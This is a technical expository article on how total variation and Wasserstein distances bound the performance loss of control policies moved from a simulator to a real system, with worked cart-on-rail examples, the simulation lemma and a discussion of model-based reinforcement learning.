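# Total variation and Wasserstein distance in robustness bounds for learned control policies

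## Policies, transition kernels and the two distances

A robustness bound is a mathematical limit on how much performance a control policy can lose when it runs on a system slightly different from the one it was developed on. The limit depends on the size of that difference. A control policy is a rule that picks an action from the current state or observation, for instance how hard to drive a motor given the position of the machine. Designers often train the policy on a model of the system, typically a simulator. Jiang (2018) gives the usual reason in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*: reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error from rewards, often needs too many samples for direct use in the real world, so practitioners train in a simulator and transfer the result. The real machine then behaves a little differently from the simulator because of friction,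 wear and sensor delay.

Such a bound needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and much of the literature uses either total variation distance or Wasserstein distance. Total variation compares the probabilities that the two distributions assign to events, while Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, trace the model approximation problem to Fox's 1971 work on replacing a large decision problem with a finite one, and credit Müller (1997) with the general treatment through distances between distributions.

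### A cart on a rail

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition kernel is the probability distribution of the next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution does not depend on earlier states or actions.

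For example, a cart sits on a straight rail with a mark painted on it. The state is the cart's position in centimetres, and the action is a push that should move the cart a chosen distance before it comes to rest. Because the wheels slip, the same push from the same position can leave the cart in different places, and the transition kernel describes that spread. The reward is 1 when the cart rests on the mark, falls by 0.1 for each centimetre away from it, and is 0 at ten centimetres or more. One possible policy sets the chosen distance to the distance remaining to the mark.

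The system together with the policy that drives it forms the closed loop. Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, and the cart's position follows a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards along that sequence:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s.

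With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. By the Bellman equation, the value of the current state equals the current reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many control papers minimise a cost rather than maximise a reward, but a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so their results carry over.

### Two kinds of robustness bound

Let P be the true kernel and P̂ the model, also called the nominal kernel. The rewards are the same under both. V denotes values under P, and V̂ denotes values under P̂. A robustness bound may limit either of two quantities, which are easy to confuse.

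One is the fixed-policy gap, the change in value when the same policy runs under P instead of P̂. It tells an engineer how far to trust the score that a policy earned in the simulator. A bound on it takes only a few lines. Subtract the Bellman equation for V̂^π from the one for V^π. The rewards cancel, and after adding and subtracting one term the difference at state s is

V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) = γ E_P[V^π − V̂^π] + γ ( E_P[V̂^π] − E_P̂[V̂^π] ),

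where both expectations run over the next state. Call the largest absolute gap over all states G, and the largest absolute value of the last bracket m. Then G ≤ γG + γm, and therefore

G ≤ γm / (1 − γ).

The number m is a one-step error. It compares the average of a single function, the model's value function, under the two next-state distributions. The factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9, accounts for the accumulation of one-step errors over time. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, proves an exact version for finite problems, known as the simulation lemma:

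Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π.

Here Q is the value of taking a given action and then following π, and P̂^π is the transition matrix of the closed loop in the model. The inverse matrix expands into I + γP̂^π + γ²(P̂^π)² + …, so the formula sums the discounted one-step errors along the paths the model predicts. The inequality above is cruder because it uses the worst one-step error at every step.

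The other quantity is the loss of the model-optimal policy. Suppose π̂ is the best policy under P̂, and V⋆ is the best value that any policy could achieve under P. The loss is V⋆(s) − V^π̂(s), the performance forgone by optimising for the wrong kernel. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, call it the robustness error and split it in two. In terms of reward, with V̂⋆ for the best value under the model, the split reads

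V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V⋆ − V̂⋆) + (V̂⋆ − V^π̂).

The first bracket compares the optimal values under the two kernels. The second is the fixed-policy gap of π̂, since V̂⋆ is the value of π̂ in the model. Each bracket is at most γ/(1 − γ) times a one-step error. Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss is so at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error in V̂⋆ over all states and actions. This bound is practical because solving the model already gives V̂⋆. Zhou and colleagues also give a bound that uses only the true optimal value function, but its factor is 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is ten times larger at γ = 0.9.

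The fixed-policy gap can be large while the loss is zero. Bozkurt and colleagues recall the classical case of a system with linear dynamics, additive zero-mean noise and a quadratic cost, where a model that omits the noise still yields the optimal policy. For a cart of this kind, with noise variance σ² and an optimal cost that grows as ps², the model's total cost is too low by γσ²p/(1 − γ) from every starting point. The loss can also be positive while the gap is zero. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a hard push derails the cart. The model-optimal policy never pushes hard and its simulated score is exactly right, but the real cart would have done better with hard pushes. A bound on the loss therefore requires the model to be accurate for actions that π̂ avoids as well as for those it takes.

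Another approach, covered later, is to design the policy from the start against an ambiguity set, the set of all kernels within a chosen distance of the model.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, list an equivalent definition as half the sum (for continuous distributions, half the integral) of the absolute difference between the two probability densities.

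The remaining definition uses couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution of two random outcomes, one following each distribution. Total variation is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two outcomes differ.

The three definitions of total variation distance agree. The gap in probability is largest on the event containing every outcome to which the first distribution gives more probability than the second. Since both distributions sum to one, the surplus on that event equals the deficit everywhere else, so it is half of the total absolute difference. In a coupling, the two outcomes can coincide at each point with at most the smaller of the two probabilities. When the coupling reaches this limit at every point, the probability that the outcomes differ is also equal to the surplus.

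The cart is an example small enough to compute by hand. It stands at 0, one centimetre short of the mark, and the policy's action is a push of one centimetre. The table lists where the cart lands in the model and on two real machines, one with a slick rail and one with a brake that sometimes fails.

| Landing position | 0 cm | 1 cm (the mark) | 2 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
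| Slick rail | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Faulty brake | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The probabilities of landing at 0, 1 and 2 cm differ between the model and the slick rail by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in absolute value. The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.2. The event "the cart lands at 2 cm" attains this distance, since its probability is 0.4 on the rail and 0.2 in the model. A coupling that leaves 0.8 of the probability in place and moves 0.1 from 0 cm and 0.1 from 1 cm to 2 cm also attains it.

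For the faulty brake the differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and the total variation distance is again 0.2. An overshoot of 1 centimetre counts the same as an overshoot of 19 centimetres, because the definition does not depend on the distance between positions.

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set of outcomes with probability one. In the model, the support is {0, 1, 2}, and with the faulty brake it also contains 20. If two supports have no point in common, total variation is one, its maximum, however close the supports are. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference between distributions, is then infinite.

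### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, or W1, is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It depends on a state metric, which is a chosen distance between states. For the cart's position, the obvious choice is distance in centimetres. If the state also included velocity, someone would have to decide how many centimetres should count the same as a velocity difference of one centimetre per second.

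Formally, W1 is the smallest expected distance between the two outcomes over all couplings. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of moving probability mass, compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. A coupling can split the mass at a point. For example, if one distribution puts all its mass at a single point and the other puts half at each of two points, the coupling sends half the mass to each. When each distribution puts all its mass at a single point, W1 is the distance between the two points.

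Moving 0.1 of the mass by two centimetres and another 0.1 by one centimetre turns the model's distribution into the slick rail's, which gives a W1 of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 cm. We can check this with Gibbs and Su's formula for positions on a line, where W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The model's cumulative probabilities at 0 and 1 cm are 0.2 and 0.8, and the slick rail's are 0.1 and 0.6. The gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, each over one centimetre, add up to 0.3 cm. With the faulty brake, 0.1 of the mass moves twenty centimetres and another 0.1 moves nineteen, so W1 is 3.9 cm, thirteen times the slick rail's, although the total variation is the same.

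W1 also has a dual form, which uses Lipschitz constants instead of couplings. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The cart's reward, for example, has Lipschitz constant 0.1 per centimetre. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) illustrates the constant K as a limit on steepness, with the graph staying between two lines of slope K and −K drawn through any of its points. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W1 is the largest difference between a function's expected values under the two distributions, over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

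Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Let f be such a function and take any coupling of outcomes X and Y. Then E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] is the average of f(X) − f(Y), which cannot exceed the average distance between X and Y. The other half is that the largest difference in means over all such functions equals the smallest average distance over all couplings. We can check that a coupling calculated by hand is optimal by finding a function whose difference in means equals the coupling's average distance. The function f(x) = x has Lipschitz constant 1, and its mean is 1.0 cm in the model, 1.3 cm on the slick rail and 4.9 cm with the faulty brake. The differences from the model, 0.3 and 3.9 cm, equal the average distances under the couplings above, so neither coupling can be improved.

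### One frame for both

Both distances are integral probability metrics. Such a metric is the largest difference between a test function's expectations under two distributions, taken over a fixed class of functions. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes it as the largest difference in expectation that an observer can find by looking at the two random outcomes through a function from the class. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), functions with values between −1/2 and 1/2 give total variation, and functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 give W1.

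Rescaling a function to fit its class gives two inequalities that hold for any function f with a finite range or a finite Lipschitz constant, respectively:

|E_P[f] − E_P̂[f]| ≤ (range of f) × (total variation),

|E_P[f] − E_P̂[f]| ≤ (Lipschitz constant of f) × W1,

where the range is the difference between the largest and smallest values of f. These connect the distances to control, because the one-step error m is a difference of exactly this kind, with a value function in the place of f. To cover a whole kernel, one takes the distance between next-state distributions for each state and action and keeps the largest.

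If f is the cart's reward after the push, its range is 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 0.1 per centimetre. The expected reward is 0.96 in the model. On the slick rail it falls by 0.01 to 0.95, while the upper bound on the drop is 0.2 from total variation and 0.03 from W1. With the faulty brake it falls by 0.19 to 0.77. The total variation bound is still 0.2, now almost exact, but the W1 bound is 0.39 because W1 counts all nineteen centimetres of overshoot, although the reward stops falling after ten. Which distance gives the tighter bound depends on how the kernel is wrong and on the shape of the function.

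Both distances trade some precision for generality, since each covers a whole class of functions. Zhou and colleagues also use the difference in expectation for the one value function that matters, and they point out that this gives a tighter bound, while W1 is easier to interpret. The two distances also require different properties of the value function. A bounded reward gives every policy a value function with a finite range. A finite Lipschitz constant is harder to guarantee, because a policy that switches abruptly between actions can have a value function that jumps. For long-run average cost, *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023) notes that total variation bounds the fixed-policy gap for any policy, whereas a Wasserstein bound that holds across policies is generally unavailable unless the policies are themselves Lipschitz.

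Gibbs and Su warn that some authors define total variation as twice the quantity above, so that it runs from 0 to 2. Control papers often use this doubled version, as Bozkurt and colleagues do. *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) gets the same scale by taking the largest difference over functions with values between −1 and 1. A distance of 0.4 on that scale is 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale used here, so anyone who combines a distance from one paper with a bound from another has to check for the factor of two.

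### Total variation as a Wasserstein distance

Total variation is the Wasserstein distance W1 under the discrete metric, which puts every two distinct states one unit apart, whatever their physical positions. The expected distance under a coupling is then the probability that the two outcomes differ, and the minimum of this probability over all couplings is total variation. The dual form gives the same result, because under this metric a function has Lipschitz constant at most 1 exactly when its values differ by at most 1. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) rely on this fact in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* when they replace a continuous environment with a discrete model and use total variation wherever their general theory has W1.

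For other metrics on a finite set of states, Gibbs and Su prove that W1 lies between two multiples of total variation:

(smallest distance between distinct states) × (total variation) ≤ W1 ≤ (largest distance between states) × (total variation).

If the cart can only rest on whole centimetres from 0 to 20, a total variation of 0.2 means that W1 is between 0.2 and 4 cm. The slick rail, at 0.3 cm, is near the bottom of that range, and the faulty brake, at 3.9 cm, is near the top. On a continuous rail, distinct positions can be arbitrarily close, so total variation no longer gives a positive lower bound on W1. Two kernels can then have a W1 distance close to zero even when their total variation is at its maximum.

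## How total variation reaches one, and what that does to a performance bound

Total variation equals one minus the overlap of the two distributions. If p and q are their probability densities, then

TV = 1 − ∫ min(p, q),

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete outcomes. This follows from the definition of total variation as half the integral of |p − q|. At every point |p − q| = p + q − 2 min(p, q), and since p and q each integrate to one, half the integral of the right-hand side is 1 − ∫ min(p, q).

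Total variation is exactly one whenever two supports have no point in common, because the smaller of p and q in the formula is then zero everywhere. This holds whether the supports are a micrometre or a kilometre apart.

### Models with no overlap

Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which an action moves the state from s to either s − c₁ or s + c₁, each with probability one half. In the model, the state moves to s − c₂ or s + c₂ with the same probabilities. If c₁ and c₂ are positive and unequal, these outcomes never coincide, so total variation is one. W1 is |c₁ − c₂|, because each half of the probability has to move that far. If c₁ is 10 cm, a model with c₂ = 10.1 cm and a model with c₂ = 15 cm both have a total variation of one, but their W1 distances are 0.1 cm and 5 cm.

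In the original example, the starting state is drawn uniformly from an interval, which creates some overlap. If the interval has width w and the upward and downward halves stay apart, total variation after the step is |c₁ − c₂|/w, up to a maximum of one. This overlap does not tighten a robustness bound, because the bound compares the next-state distributions from each state separately.

In a deterministic system, every next-state distribution is a point mass. In *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, Kara and Yüksel consider the usual description in robust control, where the real system is F(x, u) + ΔF(x, u) and F is the model. Any nonzero ΔF puts the two point masses in different places, so total variation is at its maximum (2 on their scale). Shrinking ΔF does not reduce the total variation unless ΔF reaches zero. They conclude that convergence in total variation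 is too strong a requirement for such systems.

Total variation can also be one when the supports intersect. A continuous distribution assigns probability zero to any single point, so its total variation distance from a point mass is one, even if its support contains that point. The distance between a deterministic machine and any model with Gaussian noise is therefore one, however small the noise and however accurate the model's mean. The distance is also one between the empirical distribution of a finite sample of recorded outcomes and any continuous distribution, which complicates estimation, as a later section explains.

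Asadi and colleagues add that the choice of distance matters most in high-dimensional state spaces, where the true distribution usually lies on a lower-dimensional surface. Two curves in a plane, for example, typically cross only at isolated points. If each distribution spreads smoothly along its own curve, those points have zero probability, so the distributions have no overlap even when the curves are close together.

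### Gaussian noise

Noise in both the system and the model removes the exact saturation, but total variation can still be very close to one. Suppose the true next state has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and the model has the same spread but a mean that is off by δ. The two densities cross halfway between the means. On each side of the crossing, the smaller density is the tail of the Gaussian whose mean is on the other side. Each tail begins δ/2 from its own mean and has probability Φ(−δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The overlap is the sum of the two tails, so

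TV = 1 − 2Φ(−δ/2σ) = 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1.

| Shift δ/σ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.683 | 0.954 | 0.997 |

For small shifts, total variation is about 0.4 δ/σ. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the same slope, 1/√(2π), for unit-variance Gaussians in any number of dimensions, where δ is the straight-line distance between the means.

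Total variation depends only on the ratio δ/σ, so for a fixed simulator error, making a machine more precise worsens the performance bound. Suppose a simulator places a cart half a millimetre too far along its rail. If the cart's stopping position has a standard deviation of 5 mm, the total variation is 0.04. If better bearings reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 mm, the same error gives a total variation of 0.99.

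Total variation also grows with the number of state variables that shift. A shift of 0.4σ in one variable gives a total variation of 0.16. If a hundred independent variables each shift by 0.4σ, the means are 4σ apart and total variation is 0.95.

A model can also have the right mean and the wrong spread. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) notes that total variation has no known closed form in general and derives upper and lower bounds that agree up to a constant factor. In one dimension, direct integration gives a total variation of 0.32 if the model's standard deviation is half the true one, and 0.80 if it is a tenth.

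### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard performance bound in total variation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration, where it linked the number of visits to each state and action to the error in a policy's estimated value.

Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let ε be the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions, over all states and actions. The Bellman equations gave G ≤ γG + γm in the previous section, and hence G ≤ γm/(1 − γ), where G is the largest fixed-policy gap and m the one-step error in V̂^π. That error is at most ε times the range of V̂^π. Since V̂^π lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), m is at most εR/(1 − γ), and therefore

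G ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the range of the value function, because the policy can lose all future reward after a single wrong transition. The other was already in the bound γm/(1 − γ), because the model can be wrong again at every later step. If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

Kara and Yüksel prove a bound of the same form for systems whose controller receives only noisy readings of the state. Their bound uses the largest absolute cost instead of the range, which doubles the result for costs between 0 and R. Subtracting R/2 from every cost removes the doubling, since it shifts all values equally. The ε in their bound is also the largest distance over all states and actions. One of their counterexamples, described in a later section, shows that it is not enough for the distance to shrink to zero at each state and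 action separately.

### When two trajectories part

The simulation lemma overstates the gap when ε is not small. A coupling argument shows where the excess comes from and gives a tighter bound.

Run the true system and the model side by side from the same state. While both are in the same state, let the policy take the same action in both, and draw the two next states from the coupling that makes them differ with the smallest possible probability. This probability is the total variation distance, which is at most ε. The trajectories are therefore still together at step t with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. They earn the same reward while they are together, and after they part their rewards at any step differ by at most R. Summing over time gives

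|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ R Σ γ^t [1 − (1 − ε)^t] = R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which simplifies to

γεR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

The simulation lemma replaces 1 − (1 − ε)^t, the largest possible probability that the trajectories have diverged by step t, with the larger quantity tε. With ε = 0.1, tε reaches one at the tenth step and keeps growing, although no probability can exceed one. Lobel and Parr identify this as the flaw in the usual proof, which adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, without limit.

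Lobel and Parr's proof tracks the overlap between the two state distributions over time. At each step the overlap keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its previous size, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)^t, as in the coupling argument. They take rewards between 0 and 1 and measure the model error as the sum of absolute differences, which is 2ε in the notation used here. With these conversions and no reward error, their theorem is the formula above.

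They also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for every γ and ε, some pair of systems attains it exactly. Their example has two states, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. In the true system each state leads back to itself, so the value of the rewarding state is 1/(1 − γ). In the model, the rewarding state leads to the other one with probability ε at each step, and the system never returns. The value of the rewarding state is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), as if the discount factor had been lowered from γ to γ(1 − ε), and the difference between the two values equals the bound.

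This example shows that no smaller bound in terms of γ, ε and R alone can hold for every system. The gap in a particular system may still be far below the bound. In the example, one wrong transition loses all future reward. If the reward in the second state were 0.99 instead of 0, the gap would be a hundred times smaller with the same ε. A tighter bound therefore requires information about how much value differs between the states the model predicts and the states the system actually reaches. The Wasserstein bounds in the next section use this information.

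Lobel and Parr split the loss of the model-optimal policy into two parts, much as Zhou and colleagues do, and obtain a bound on it twice as large as this one.

### When the bound is vacuous

At ε = 1 the coupling bound equals γR/(1 − γ), which is the largest possible gap between two systems with the same rewards, so the bound is vacuous. Both runs start in the same state with the same policy, so their first expected rewards are equal, and each later reward can differ by at most R. The bound is the same for a deterministic simulator that is wrong by a micrometre at every step and for a simulator of a different machine.

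The bound becomes nearly vacuous well before ε reaches one. The table gives both versions for R = 1, where the largest possible gap is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

| One-step total variation ε | Simulation lemma, γ = 0.9 | Coupling bound, γ = 0.9 | Simulation lemma, γ = 0.99 | Coupling bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 99 | 49.7 |
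| 0.1 | 9 | 4.7 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 8.2 | 4,950 | 98.0 |
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 9,900 | 99 |

The simulation lemma is vacuous once ε reaches 1 − γ, where the coupling bound is only about half the maximum. The coupling bound never exceeds the maximum, but a bound of 90.8 out of 99 is almost useless in practice. The doubled coupling bound, which applies to the loss of the model-optimal policy, reaches the largest possible loss, R/(1 − γ), at ε = (1 − γ)/γ. This is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

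When γ = 0.99, the coupling bound guarantees that the fixed-policy gap stays below a tenth of its maximum only if ε is at most about 0.0011. With Gaussian noise, this means the model's mean can be off by at most about 0.003 standard deviations of the noise. Few simulators of physical machines are that accurate.

Averaging over states can help. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, quote a version of the lemma that averages both the gap and the model error over the states the policy visits in the long run on the real system. The proof changes only in one place. If the current state has the long-run distribution, so does the next one, so the average gap appears on both sides of the inequality, just as G does in G ≤ γG + γm. The result is γR/(1 − γ)² times the average one-step total variation. (The quoted version uses the sum of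 absolute differences, which makes it twice as large.)

Suppose a deterministic simulator is right on 99 per cent of the steps the policy takes and wrong on the rest. The largest one-step distance is one, so the worst-case bound is vacuous. The average distance is only 0.01, so with γ = 0.9 and R = 1 the average gap is at most 0.9, compared with a largest possible gap of 9. This can happen in a warehouse or a card game, where a simulator can predict most transitions exactly. A simulator of a physical machine is usually slightly wrong at every step, so the average distance is also close to one.

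### What total variation offers in return

Neither derivation above assumes anything about how the rewards, policy or dynamics depend on the state, except that the rewards stay within a given range. The reward may drop from 1 to 0 at the edge of a table, the policy may switch abruptly between full throttle and full brake, and the dynamics may jump when a wheel hits a kerb. The derivations also need no metric on the state space. The coupling argument holds even for policies that depend on the whole history, because two coupled trajectories have the same history until they first differ.

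The same ε covers every event as well as every reward. For any event that depends only on the first t steps, such as the cart hitting the end of the rail within that time, the probabilities in the model and on the real system differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, because the event can occur in one run but not the other only if the two runs have diverged. With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the difference is at most 0.049, so if the model puts the probability of a collision at 0.01, the real probability is at most 0.059. This bound holds even when a tiny difference in the cart's position separates a collision from a near miss.

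This guarantee is weak for rare failures because the error adds to the probability instead of multiplying it. If the model predicts one collision in a million runs, the bound with the same ε allows a collision in almost one run in twenty. To certify a failure rate of one in a million over 50 steps, an engineer would need ε below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Total variation also counts model errors that don't affect performance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes an environment that contains a television playing static. A simulator that leaves out the static still gives every policy exactly the right value, because the static affects neither the rewards nor the relevant part of the state. But if the state includes the screen, the simulator almost never predicts the next state correctly, so total variation is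 close to one.

### Use in model-based reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program fits a model to recorded transitions and improves the policy with data from that model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used total variation to ask how far such a program should rely on its model. They wanted a guarantee that the real return η of a new policy is at least its return η̂ in the model minus a penalty C, so that any improvement larger than C in the model would also be an improvement in reality. With rewards between −r and r, their penalty is

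C = 2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ).

Here ε_m is the model's expected total variation error on states visited by the old policy, which collected the data, at the time step where that error is largest. ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the action distributions of the old and new policies. It appears because the new policy may visit states where nobody has tested the model. If the policy does not change, ε_π is zero and C reduces to the simulation lemma, since the range of the rewards is 2r.

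The penalty C is very large for realistic values. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, returns span 100. If the new policy chooses a different action one time in a hundred and the model is perfect, C is already 200, twice that span.

Janner and colleagues then considered short simulated runs, or rollouts, that branch off from real states and last k steps. A longer rollout shows more of the new policy's behaviour but accumulates more model error. They found that their bound, taken literally, is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. This is because, apart from a common factor of 2r/(1 − γ), each additional step in the model reduces the penalty by γ^k ε_π but increases it by ε_m + 2ε_π, which is always at least twice as large.

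The term 2ε_π in the increase comes from assuming that model error grows with policy change at a fixed, pessimistic rate. Janner and colleagues instead measured this growth by training models on one policy's data and testing them on later policies. They found that with more training data, the error rose more slowly as the policy changed. If ε_m′ denotes the model's error on the new policy's own states, one more rollout step increases the penalty by only ε_m′, so the step is worthwhile as long as ε_m′ is less than γ^k ε_π. This supports using short rollouts when the model is sufficiently accurate.

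The resulting algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), performed well on simulated robots. On a four-legged robot called Ant, it needed 300,000 steps to match what soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, achieved in 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these gave worse policies than shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

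These results do not show that the bound was informative. The benchmarks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes each next state deterministically, while the learned models predict a Gaussian distribution. The exact total variation between the two is one, however accurate the model is, so ε_m′ could never fall below γ^k ε_π. Janner and colleagues used the model's prediction loss on held-out data as a stand-in for total variation. Their analysis explains why short rollouts can be better than long ones, but it does not give a usable estimate of how much return a policy will lose.

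*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) raises two further objections to bounds of this kind. First, the bounds offer guidance on training a model, by reducing its error on the recorded data, but not on when to trust it or how to use it. Second, they penalise any policy that differs from the old one, even when the model is almost perfect and a search over all policies would be safe.

This second property is useful in some applications. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021) covers tasks where a policy must keep certain costs, such as collisions, below a limit while it maximises reward. It bounds the change in performance from the current policy to a new one, and the penalty is zero when the two policies are the same, whatever the model error. Small policy updates therefore have a small penalty even with a poor model. The paper includes the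 factor of one half in its distance between policies but not in its distance between transition kernels, so the two errors are on different scales.

### Simulator learning in 2026

Recent work still begins from the simulation lemma but often replaces total variation at a later stage. Dann and colleagues use the lemma to train simulators. They want every policy to score close to its real value in the simulator, but searching over all policies takes a lot of computation. Since the lemma bounds the gap for every policy by the largest one-step total variation, they reduce one-step errors instead. A second program, the critic, searches for a function with values between −1 and 1 whose average differs as much as possible between real and simulated next states. The largest such difference is twice the total variation. Training alternates between this search and updates to the simulator that reduce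 the difference.

Training reduces the average error on the recorded data, but a policy may often visit states and actions that the data rarely covers. The guarantee therefore includes a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio between a policy's discounted number of visits to a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. If the critic finds the best possible function, the value gap is at most γRκ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation on the data. The discounted visits of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so κ is at least that large and supplies the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) found in the simulation lemma.

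Dann and colleagues recommend the total variation critic only for discrete state spaces. For continuous ones they call total variation "too strong" and switch to a critic based on W1, partly because saturation can stall training. Training changes a simulator's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest, which is computed from the gradient of the error. When the real and simulated next states have no overlap, total variation stays at one after any small change to the parameters, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement.

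Hemo and colleagues look for a use for simulators whose error is large. They note that a program can treat simulated data as real when total variation is small, but that mixing the two kinds of data biases the result when it is large. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each simulated transition by the ratio of its real to its simulated probability. It fails for the same reason that total variation reaches one. If the simulator and the real system are both deterministic and disagree, their transition distributions do not overlap, so the ratio is either zero or infinite.

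Their alternative is a control variate, a quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the one being estimated. The method estimates a policy's value from real data and uses the simulator only to cancel some of the random variation in that estimate, so the simulator's errors do not bias the target. How well this works depends on the difference between the expected values of the next state on the real system and in the simulator. Like the one-step error m, this difference involves only a single function, and it can be small even when total variation is one. The method still uses importance weights, but only for how often the policy reaches each state and action. The real and simulated distributions of these state-action pairs are closer than those of complete transitions.

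Total variation fits better where states and actions are finite, as in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a fleet of units, such as shops or vending machines, that follow a policy optimised in a simulator while demand slowly changes. Its bounds for fixed policies have the same structure as the simulation lemma. If the change per period is small, the simulator's policy falls short of the best fixed policy by at most an amount proportional to that change, and this bound grows with the number of periods.

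The difficulty in this setting is measuring the model error. When a change in demand affects only an action that the policy never takes, the records don't show it. A shop that sells out doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. If the change continues, the total loss grows with the square of the number of periods, and refitting the simulator to the shop's own sales does not help. A bound on the loss needs an ε that also covers the larger orders the shop has never placed, and the shop has to place some of them to measure it.

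## How Wasserstein distance bounds the loss of performance

Unlike a total variation bound, a Wasserstein bound uses how steeply the reward changes with the state and whether the closed loop brings nearby states together or drives them apart. The reward's Lipschitz constant, L_r, measures the first. The Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop kernel, K, measures the second. K is the largest ratio of the W1 distance between two next-state distributions to the distance between the states that produced them. If a cart covers half the remaining distance to its mark in each step, two carts that start 4 cm apart end the step 2 cm apart, so K is 0.5. Random slip with the same distribution at every position leaves K unchanged, because a coupling can give both carts the same slip.

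### How the error grows from step to step

Let Δ be the largest W1 distance, over all states, between the true and modelled next-state distributions under the policy. Suppose the real system and the model start in the same state, and let D_n be the W1 distance between their state distributions after n steps. Then D₁ is at most Δ. From the second step on, D_n reflects both the model's new error at that step and the effect of its earlier errors.

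To bound D_n, Asadi and colleagues compare both distributions with a third, which follows the real system for n − 1 steps and the model for the last one. This hybrid is within Δ of the true distribution, since the two differ only in the kernel of the last step. It is within K·D_{n−1} of the model's distribution, since both take their last step in the model, which stretches distances by at most K. The triangle inequality then gives D_n ≤ K·D_{n−1} + Δ, and since D₀ is zero,

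D_n ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

With K = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2Δ, however long the run is. With K = 1, it can grow by Δ at every step and reach 100Δ after a hundred steps. With K = 1.1, the upper bound after a hundred steps is about 138,000Δ.

The Wasserstein bound takes into account that a closed loop with K below 1 keeps shrinking old errors. The coupling argument for total variation leaves this out, so it allows the rewards of two trajectories to differ forever once they have separated.

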